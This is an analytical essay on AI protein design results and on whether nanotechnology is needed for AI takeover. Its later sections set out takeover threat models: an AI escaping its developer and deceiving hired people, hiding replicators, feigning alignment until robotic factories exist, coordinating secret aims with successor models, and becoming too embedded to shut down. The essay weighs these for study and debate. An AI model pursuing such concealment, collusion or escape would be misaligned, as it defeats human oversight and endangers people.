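Proteins are the best available test of how far computation can go towards making molecular machinery. A protein designer can send a list of sequences to a laboratory and learn within weeks which ones work, whereas nobody can yet order the parts of a stiff nanomachine. Proponents of nanotechnology also expected proteins to come first. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed learning to design proteins and then using them to build more capable devices. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario began with an AI that could predict how proteins fold, and in If Anyone Builds It he and Soares still expect proteins to serve as tools for making smaller, more precise tools.

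### The folding problem

The folding problem is to work out a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that trying every shape would be hopeless. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Checking ten trillion of them a second would take about 10²⁷ years. Many real proteins fold in less than a second, so they don't search at random, but nobody knew how to calculate the final shape reliably.

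In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that finding the best fold is "NP-hard" in some simplified models of proteins, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The proofs concern the worst cases, and proteins in cells are probably not among them, since a protein that could not fold quickly would be of little use to a cell. This weakens the argument, which some people made from the proofs, that even a superintelligence might be unable to find the best fold.

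Practical results were discouraging too. Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods in CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins while other groups measure them. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved only slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and difficult proteins "remained intractable".

In 2018 the AI company DeepMind entered a program called AlphaFold, which did much better, and in 2020 it entered a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2. The contest's main score averages the percentages of the protein's amino acids that the program places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) of their measured positions. A prediction with 75% within 1 ångström, 95% within 2 and all within 4 would score 92.5. Chemistry World reported that AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. A score of about 90 is considered competitive with experiment.

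AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. As Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explained in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, it first collects related sequences from other organisms and lines them up. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often does harm unless the other also changes, so amino acids that change together are probably neighbours. The program keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it many times, using what it has learned from known proteins about which arrangements fit together. It then turns the table into positions in space, refines the result several more times, and estimates how reliable each part is.

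### What AlphaFold learned from

This success supports two different conclusions about a superintelligence. Rothman (2023) writes in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold achieved a "half-century-old dream" but relied on decades of experimentally measured structures.

DeepMind's announcement, *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020), put the number of structures at about 170,000. That was roughly the size of the whole Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, at the end of 2020. However, Jumper and colleagues used only structures released by 30 April 2018, when the archive held about 140,000, so that figure is closer to what AlphaFold could have learned from. Many of those structures were near-duplicates. A common estimate of the average cost of measuring a structure is roughly $100,000, so measuring all 140,000 again would cost about $14 billion.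 Training took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks.

To get more from these data, AlphaFold's designers also had an early version predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new version on those as well as on the measured structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while the finished system made confident predictions for 58%.

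Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly cite AlphaFold as a case of an AI finding the answer in existing data. AlphaFold was also far from superintelligent, which suggests that other problems considered intractable may be easier than they look. But a designer of stiff nanomachines would have no such archive of measured structures. AlphaFold also used a huge collection of natural protein sequences, which amounts to a record of which changes survived natural selection, and a part such as a diamond gear has no relatives in other organisms to compare it with.

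### From shapes to machines

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from a given sequence, while a designer has to find a sequence that does a particular job, and some jobs are much harder than others.

| Task | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Predict a structure | The shape into which a given sequence folds |
| Design a binder | A new sequence that folds as planned and has a surface that sticks to a chosen target |
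| Design an enzyme | A pocket that places a few atoms very precisely during a reaction, then releases the product |
| Design a machine with moving parts | Several shapes, the order in which the machine passes through them, and a source of energy that drives it forward |

Designing proteins is in one respect easier than predicting how every natural protein folds, because engineers can choose sequences that fold dependably. Drexler made this argument in 1981, and it was a good forecast. The testing company Adaptyv reports that it could produce 95% of the proteins that an AI designed in one large 2026 trial.

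Protein structure prediction is now very reliable for simple cases. In the 2024 CASP contest, the assessors found that for every protein domain (a compact unit that folds by itself), at least one entrant had predicted the overall fold correctly. Shapes that change when proteins bind to each other were still difficult to predict, and those matter most for molecular machines.

### Binders

A binder is a small protein that sticks to one chosen protein. Many medicines work by binding to something in the body. In August 2026 Anthropic published a trial, *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, in which two of its AI models designed binders for 15 targets. Outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs without knowing which model had produced each one. Of these, 354 bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. That is a success rate of 27%, compared with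 the usual 10 to 15%. The better-performing model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 35% when it worked on one target at a time.

The technical report *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) states that, of the designs Claude ranked first for each target, 49% bound. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open design contest, and Claude's best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the contest winner. Early projects in this field had to screen between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find any binders, while recent ones find them among tens or hundreds.

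This is strong evidence that better design can replace experiments. Claude also could not learn from its mistakes, since the laboratories tested everything in a single round after it had finished. But it relied on existing tools and human expertise rather than working from first principles. It ran ten specialised programs that generate protein structures, along with others that choose sequences and predict whether a design will bind. Researchers had written about 16,000 words of instructions on how to run such a project. They also gave Claude $10,000 of computing for each target when it worked on one at a time. Nobody measured the structure of any of the designs, so it is unclear how many bound in the way Claude intended.

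Predictions of binding also remain imperfect. Before the trial, Shanehsazzadeh tested several programs on 3,532 older designs, of which 391 had bound. A perfect ranking, with every binder above every failure, would score 1, and a random one about 0.11. The best combination of programs scored 0.66. One of these programs was ESMFold2, which a non-profit laboratory released in 2026. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that ESMFold2 has also generated working binders for five disease targets.

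### GPT-6 without a specialist's training

In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2, could do more of the work of protein design itself. The model received the three-dimensional structures of five targets and the sites where the new proteins should attach. It then reasoned about possible shapes and wrote code to construct them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports binding for all five targets.

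A specialised model still chose the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes, and others selected the most promising candidates. The company Onava then made 322 of the proteins and found that 35 (10.9%) bound. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026), a news report, gives the totals for the five targets as 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1, so success on the last target depends on a single design. According to the report, nobody has yet tested whether the proteins bind only to their targets, whether they last, or whether they have any useful biological effect.

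The hit rate was lower than Claude's, but Claude relied on specialised programs for the shapes as well. It was also lower than the 19% that the inventors of RFdiffusion, a specialised program, reported in 2023. Those trials used different targets and tests, so the percentages give only a rough comparison. In a computer test of building proteins around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). However, OpenAI wrote about an earlier protein model that it is often unclear whether computer scores translate into real-world usefulness.

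OpenAI's second experiment was easier, because GPT-6.2 only had to write new sequences for parts of existing proteins. In one set of antibody fragments, 128 of 182 redesigned versions (70%) bound to their target. For small binders, the rate ranged from 14% to 85%, depending on the target.

GPT-6.2 matters more to the argument about superintelligence than its hit rate suggests. AlphaFold's designers built it for one task, whereas GPT-6.2 can also write software and prove theorems. It used general knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology to work out shapes that bind, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by solving engineering problems through thought. But the model remains poor at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, and some of its scores on computer tests may come from memory of published answers, as oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026)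 notes.

### Enzymes and moving parts

An enzyme must bind a molecule most tightly when the molecule's old bonds are half broken, and then release the product. A misplaced atom that would hardly affect a protein that only has to bind its target can make an enzyme useless.

Designed enzymes used to be very slow, and researchers improved them by making thousands of random variants and keeping the best. In 2025 a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed efficient enzymes without this step. They were for a simple test reaction called the Kemp elimination, for which no natural enzyme is known to have evolved. The best initial design carried out 2.8 reactions a second and was about a hundred times as efficient as earlier computer designs. Redesigning one more amino acid raised the rate to 30 a second. A typical natural enzyme carries out around 10, although the fastest reach about a million.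 The group built the framework from fragments of natural proteins, so it did not have to invent the whole enzyme.

The same year, David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed enzymes for a reaction with several steps, which is harder because the pocket must suit each step in turn. Some had shapes not found in natural enzymes of that type. Enzyme design has no good equivalent of the 27% hit rate for binders, because research groups disagree about how much activity counts as success. The best measured speeds are a better guide. For these few reactions, they are now comparable to those of ordinary natural enzymes, but most reactions a chemist might want still have no designed enzyme.

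Protein design is further behind on moving parts. Baker's group designed protein axles that fit inside protein rings, and reported in 2022 that the parts assembled and could sit at several angles to each other. But heat turned them at random, and they had no fuel to push them in one direction. The group has since made hinges that switch between two planned shapes when another molecule binds.

In 2024 another team described a protein-based motor called the Lawnmower, a small bead covered in enzymes that cut a carpet of short protein chains. The bead drifts towards places it has not yet cut, at up to 80 nanometres a second. Kinesin takes steps of about 8 nanometres, so at 200 steps a second it is 20 times as fast. The Lawnmower is an artificial motor, but its designers took the enzymes from nature. No group appears to have designed a protein motor from scratch that uses fuel to turn in a chosen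 direction, so there is no success rate to report.

### Ribosomes, DNA and cells

A better ribosome would help a designer more than a better binder, since it could make many kinds of molecule from instructions. Artificial ribosomes appear in the last chapter of the AI takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they say human researchers are already working on artificial ribosomes.

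So far, those researchers have mostly altered natural ribosomes. In 2015 a team in Illinois joined the two halves of a bacterial ribosome, which normally separate after each protein. Bacteria could live on the joined version alone, though they grew more slowly. Joining the halves lets researchers experiment on a second set of ribosomes while the cell's own set keeps it alive. Biologists have also got ribosomes to use more than a hundred amino acids that life does not normally use. Getting ribosomes to use building blocks with a different backbone is much harder, and most of these blocks work poorly. A bacterial ribosome has about 4,500 letters of RNA and more than 50 proteins, and nobody has designed one from scratch.

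DNA is easier to design with than protein because its letters pair according to a simple rule. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed, without help from AI, that one long strand and a couple of hundred short ones could fold themselves into almost any flat shape he drew. In 2022 a group in Munich made a DNA motor that turns up to 250 times a minute when researchers apply an alternating electric field. ATP synthase, a natural protein motor, turns more than a hundred times a second and gets its energy from its surroundings.

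DNA devices can copy themselves in a limited sense. In 2017, researchers at New York University made small DNA rafts that copied a pattern more than seven million times in 24 cycles, almost doubling the number of copies each time. The researchers supplied ready-made rafts and changed the temperature and light in each cycle. This demonstrates exponential growth with very low closure, because the system arranged its parts but made none of them.

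Attempts to build cells show how much biologists still do not know. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in a laboratory. Its scientists' first design, based mainly on existing knowledge, did not produce a living cell. They succeeded only after several rounds of building and testing, and even then they did not know what 149 of the genes did. They also had to put the genome into an existing cell, which supplied the first ribosomes and the membrane.

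Other groups try to build cells from non-living parts. By 2025 they could make proteins, copy DNA and get simple membranes to divide, usually in separate experiments. They had not combined these abilities in a cell that could feed itself and reproduce generation after generation. Modifying a living cell would be a faster way for an AI to make a self-replicator.

### How many trials a machine would need

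The binder results suggest how quickly a designer could move from single proteins to machines. Suppose a machine has ten new joints where one protein must bind to another, and 27% of designs for each joint work. An engineer who tested 30 designs for each joint separately would almost certainly find a working version of all ten, and one automated laboratory could run those 300 tests in a few weeks. Testing only complete machines would require far more tests, because all ten joints would work in only about one machine in 500,000 (0.27¹⁰).

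This is too optimistic, because failures cluster. Claude made 90 designs for one of its 15 targets, and none of them bound. If one joint in 15 is that difficult, a machine with ten joints has an even chance of having no such joint ((14/15)¹⁰ = 0.50). The engineer would have to redesign the other half of these machines to avoid the joints that failed. Joints that bind well separately may also fail to move properly together, and a binding test would not reveal this.

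The early part of Yudkowsky's scenario has held up well. An AI much weaker than the one he imagined solved protein folding, and designers can now get useful new proteins from a single round of ordinary laboratory tests. But six years after AlphaFold 2, moving parts, altered ribosomes and enzymes for most new reactions still take many trials. Yudkowsky guessed that getting from folding to nanotechnology would take about a week. Nobody has tested that guess, because it assumed a mind far faster than any that exists, but solving folding did not remove the other obstacles.

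Researchers have barely begun to move from proteins to rigid machines. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group at the California Institute of Technology modified a natural protein so that it joined carbon to silicon, which no known organism does. This weakens Smalley's claim that enzymes can make only the kinds of things that organisms make. Others have designed proteins on which a chosen form of mineral grows. But Arnold's protein makes small molecules, and the mineral's atoms settle into a crystal without the protein placing each one. Nobody appears to have tried to build a protein arm that places atoms one by one into a stiff part, let alone a free-living replicator made from such parts.

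AI can now help produce the data it lacks on binders. The two largest public collections held about 5,700 designs before Anthropic's trial, which added another 1,320. Enzyme design could improve in the same way, because laboratories can measure the activity of thousands of enzymes at once. To improve a protein arm that builds stiff parts, researchers would first need a quick test of whether each atom had gone to the right place, and the microscopes that can currently check this examine one small patch of surface at a time.

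## Whether the case for AI takeover needs nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares say the case for AI takeover does not need nanotechnology. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical", because they think a superintelligence would defeat humanity even if no such technology were possible. They therefore left the analysis out of their book and put it online. They don't think a superintelligence would need an overwhelming technological advantage, though they expect it to have one.

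Nanotechnology had a larger part in *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 list in which Yudkowsky described diamondoid bacteria. It was his main example for the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could easily become powerful without human infrastructure. He also used it to argue that people would get no warning and no second chance if everyone could die at the same moment. When titotal wrote *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* the next year, some people who worried about AI thought an AI would naturally choose this scenario to make sure it succeeded.

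In the 2025 book's takeover story, an AI called Sable takes over without any general ability to build things atom by atom, with or without ribosomes. It escapes from the company that made it, obtains money, and works through people it has hired or deceived. It then causes a disaster that leaves the survivors short of workers, so they come to rely on AI and robots. Molecular machines appear only in the last chapter of the story, when people can no longer stop Sable. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call that chapter their best guess about technology near the limits of physics, and add that it doesn't really matter how near an AI gets.

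In *What if he just said “Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?”*, part of the exchange between titotal and Kokotajlo, titotal assumed that an AI would have to develop nanotechnology before taking over the world. Kokotajlo replied that he had never assumed this. If an AI could take over without nanotechnology, doubts about how quickly it could build nanomachines affect how long it would still need people, not whether it could take over.

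### Who would keep the computers running

An AI depends on people to make its chips, maintain the buildings that house them, and supply electricity. It could not safely get rid of those people until something else did their work.

Participants in a forum discussion suggested that Yudkowsky illustrate the danger with a pandemic instead of nanotechnology. He answered that a pandemic could not replace nanotechnology in his argument, because a superintelligence would need its own means of manufacturing before it made sense to kill the people who kept its computers running.

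The chips would last for a while. During a 54-day training run that Meta described in 2024, faulty processors or their memory caused roughly 200 interruptions among 16,384 processors. If every fault had destroyed a processor, about 8% would have failed each year, leaving half still working after eight years. Electricity is the more urgent problem, because power stations need fuel, repairs and constant control. Replacing the chips would be hardest, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it buys parts from thousands of suppliers.

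Self-replication is important to the argument because, to do without people, an AI would have to replace thousands of connected industries or build one machine that, like an alga, needed hardly any of them. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could alter algae so that they could build enough computing hardware for it to run on.

Nobody knows how to do the last part. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* thought the biggest drawback of synthetic biology for an AI was that it offered no obvious way to make the processors AI uses. Brains show that cells can grow into powerful computers, but an AI would still have to find a way to run on neurons or something like them.

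Yudkowsky and another participant also discussed whether existing robots would be enough. He denied that a moderately intelligent AI could use them to rebuild a collapsed world economy. The other participant replied that it would not have to, because most of the economy provides food, housing, medical care and entertainment for people. An AI would need only the parts that kept it running until it could build something better. The participant admitted not knowing how quickly data centres wear out or how hard it is to run a power grid. Yudkowsky then said he expected that a superintelligence, unlike a moderately intelligent AI, could rebuild the economy with existing robots.

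That reply makes nanotechnology unnecessary even for the step where he had said an AI needed it, but it relies heavily on the AI's cleverness. Factories worldwide had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, and most were fixed to the floor and repeated one task. They could not drive to a power station or repair a cable, however well an AI controlled them. An AI might use them to build more versatile robots, if enough supplies were left, or it might force a small group of people to do the remaining work. The argument that existing robots would be enough will get stronger as companies build more robots that can move around and do many jobs.

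### Does one success suffice?

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an inventor needs only one design to work, and people often make the same argument about takeover. When a writer complained about nanotechnology in *For FAI*, one reply was that an AI would have a dozen powerful technologies to choose from, so at least one would probably work.

The arithmetic supports this reply if the routes are independent. If there are ten, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But suppose all ten depend on the same condition, such as the AI being able to hide its plans, which has a 50% chance of holding. If each route independently has a 40% chance of success when the condition holds, each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or just under 50%. Adding more routes that depend on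 the same condition could not raise it above 50%.

An AI might gain money or influence in many ways, but it seems to have far fewer ways to replace the people who run its power and chip supply.

| Way of replacing people | What could prevent it | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff nanomachines | Physical limits, or too many experiments | Perhaps not |
| Redesigned cells | Too many experiments, or no way to make fast computers from cells | Perhaps not |
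| Robots the AI seizes | Too few capable robots, or a failed seizure | Yes, once it happened |
| Factories people build for the AI | People change their minds | Yes, but they might not object |

The two microscopic routes share most of their difficulties. Both probably require a lot of laboratory work, which an AI acting without permission would have to keep secret. If experiments are slow, both routes become less likely. Robots and factories depend on ordinary engineering, so even a proof that stiff nanomachines are impossible would hardly affect that route. To this extent the many-routes defence succeeds, because objections to nanotechnology are not objections to takeover in general.

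All four routes still depend on the assumptions that an AI would want power, would be much better than people at getting it, and would not meet an equally capable AI working against it. Having more routes does not make those assumptions more likely to be true. One commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggested that more than one route could also fail for the same reason, because the smartest AI that could run on the chips available at first might not be smart enough to design advanced nanotechnology or biotechnology, and making many more chips could take years.

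The defence can also make the argument hard to test. If a critic refutes one route, a proponent can switch to another or say that a superintelligence would think of something better. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book by Yudkowsky and Soares lacks the evidence needed to support its title. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the answer. A proponent could answer much of this complaint by naming the conditions every route requires and giving evidence for each.

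### How much warning people would get

The speed of the available route determines how long people would have to react. Suppose people notice an AI's replicators when they reach size S, and the AI needs them to reach size F before it can do without people. If the doubling time is T, then

warning time = T × log₂(F/S).

If people notice at a thousandth of the final size, about ten doublings are left. The table uses doubling times from earlier in the debate.

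| Replicator | Doubling time | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's nanomachines | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Fast-growing algae or flies | About 1 day | 10 days |
| Feynman's small factories | 5 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Automated industry as a whole | 1 year | 10 years |

An AI could shorten the warning by hiding the first machines. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggests that it could build many of them in secret, or in an ordinary factory, before letting them multiply. If people noticed only when the machines had reached an eighth of their final number, three doublings would remain, which would take three years for automated industry but only three hours for Drexler's machines.

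Ten years would be enough to pass laws, inspect factories, cut off supplies or replace an AI that had behaved badly. Critics of the case for AI risk often rely on such opportunities, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Four AI researchers made one version of it in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They wrote that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity, because people would be "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". In their view, only a fully automated economy would end that dependence, and people could reconsider many times before building one.

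Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these later checkpoints would work. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, break into computer networks and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do serious damage. These are good reasons to think that people could not simply shut it down, but they don't show that an AI could make its own chips. Money and persuasion work by getting people to do things, so an AI that relied on them would still need people.

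They find the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but they say developers might not recognise a dangerous system in time, or might not agree to stop. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading AI company joined.

An AI's dependence on people also protects them only if the AI plans ahead and wants to keep running. A reckless AI could do great damage even if it had no way to survive the results. And an AI that needed workers could rule people without killing them, as human dictators do.

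### Waiting for the factories

Because factories are slow to build, a dangerous AI might behave well until people had built them. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* expected that alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) would then seem to have succeeded on the first try. The AI would befriend everyone and promote robotic factories to investors and governments. People would find out whether it was really on their side only when the factories could run without human help.

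A superintelligence might not have to do much persuading, because companies would want the profits and governments would want the lead over their rivals that Binder describes. A factory that doubled in size every year would be impossible to hide, but its owners would not want to hide it.

Visible growth is therefore a warning only if people have some other reason to distrust the AI. The same commenter thought that if an AI were only slightly smarter than people and had nothing better than robot factories, people might get "two or three shots at alignment". They would still have to agree on what to do, perhaps while the AI was advising their leaders. They would also need to see a failure to correct it, and an AI that was waiting would try to avoid showing one.

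But waiting would be risky for the AI too. AI companies replace their models every few months, so over ten years an AI with secret aims would have to make sure that dozens of successors shared those aims, or make deals with them. Every one of those systems, including the less capable ones, would have to keep the plan secret. Meanwhile, people could develop better ways of examining what AI systems want. An AI with fast nanotechnology could avoid nearly all these risks by acting as soon as it was able.

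Another commenter suggested that early superhuman AIs might want to slow AI development. A still smarter AI might threaten them as much as it threatened people, so they might use their influence to delay it until someone knew how to build it safely. That would give people more time, but the AIs would have little reason to wait if they could already build smarter AIs that shared their goals.

### Physical limits among the other objections

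Objections to nanotechnology are a small part of the wider dispute about AI catastrophe. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts criticisms of a very rapid rise in AI abilities into four kinds. They concern assumptions about growth, limits on how far an AI can improve itself, the way people construct arguments about catastrophe, and bottlenecks, including shortages of computing power and physical obstacles. Most doubts about nanomachines belong to the last kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes "AI Has No Body" in a list of objections, along with "AI Is Just Software".

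*Why They Disagree* (2026) provides some evidence of how often people use each argument. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests who appeared on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and grouped each side's arguments by the causes they relied on.

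On the question of how quickly AI could become dangerous, they counted 21 optimistic lines of reasoning. Ten held that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Only four were about physical limits or dependence on people:

- Two held that the necessary computing infrastructure would take years to build, which would give society time to respond.
- One held that the Earth does not have enough energy and materials for a runaway AI.
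- One held that a superintelligence would still depend on human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive.

The last of these uses Yudkowsky's infrastructure problem as a reason for optimism. It fails if, as he expects, an AI would foresee the problem and wait until it could look after itself.

The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that left no room for people. Koçak and colleagues do not mention nanotechnology in their summary of that argument. Another, made by ten speakers, was that AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology were advancing faster than human wisdom. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the number of people who make an argument is no measure of its strength. But the figures suggest that, at least in public conversation, most people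 who fear an AI takeover do not base their case on nanobots.

About 40% of the basic disagreements between the optimists and pessimists concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. The dispute over nanotechnology follows the same pattern, since nobody in it doubts that a hostile self-replicator would be bad.

### Whether to keep the example

Even if the argument doesn't need nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's long association with it affects how people receive his warnings. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Torres, 2025), a hostile article about the 2025 book, lists Yudkowsky's failed predictions, including one that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. The philosopher Émile Torres had earlier taken a very different view of the danger, warning in *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence* (Torres, 2019) that total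 human annihilation could be the default outcome if nobody solved the problem of control first.

The failed prediction is a fair reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, but it has little bearing on whether an AI could take over by other means. In the *Guardian*, Shariatmadari (2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*) mentions the same prediction, then points out that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and always predicting doom, "and still be right".

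Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears have asked him to choose another example. *For FAI* was written by someone with a background in materials science who was already convinced that an AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections and making allies. For this writer, nanotechnology only made the warning harder to share with colleagues. *For FAI* adds that the whole subject would have looked like science fiction if the writer had encountered the step from smart computers to nanobots before other writing on the same site had earned some goodwill.

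The post also points out that a story that specifies both a superintelligence and nanotechnology cannot be more likely than one that specifies only a superintelligence, though the extra detail may make it seem more real. This is a good objection to a forecast that nanobots will kill everyone, but a weaker one to using them as an illustration, as long as readers understand that the argument does not depend on them.

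Yudkowsky keeps the example because he thinks more familiar ones mislead people in another way. He feared that if he talked about a pandemic, people would imagine a Hollywood film in which the heroes defeat the disease and hunt down the AI. He wanted them to understand that a real superintelligence would not give them that chance. One person in the discussion had tried both approaches and found that listeners took a story about disease and coerced workers more seriously than one about nanotechnology, but fewer than ten people had heard it.
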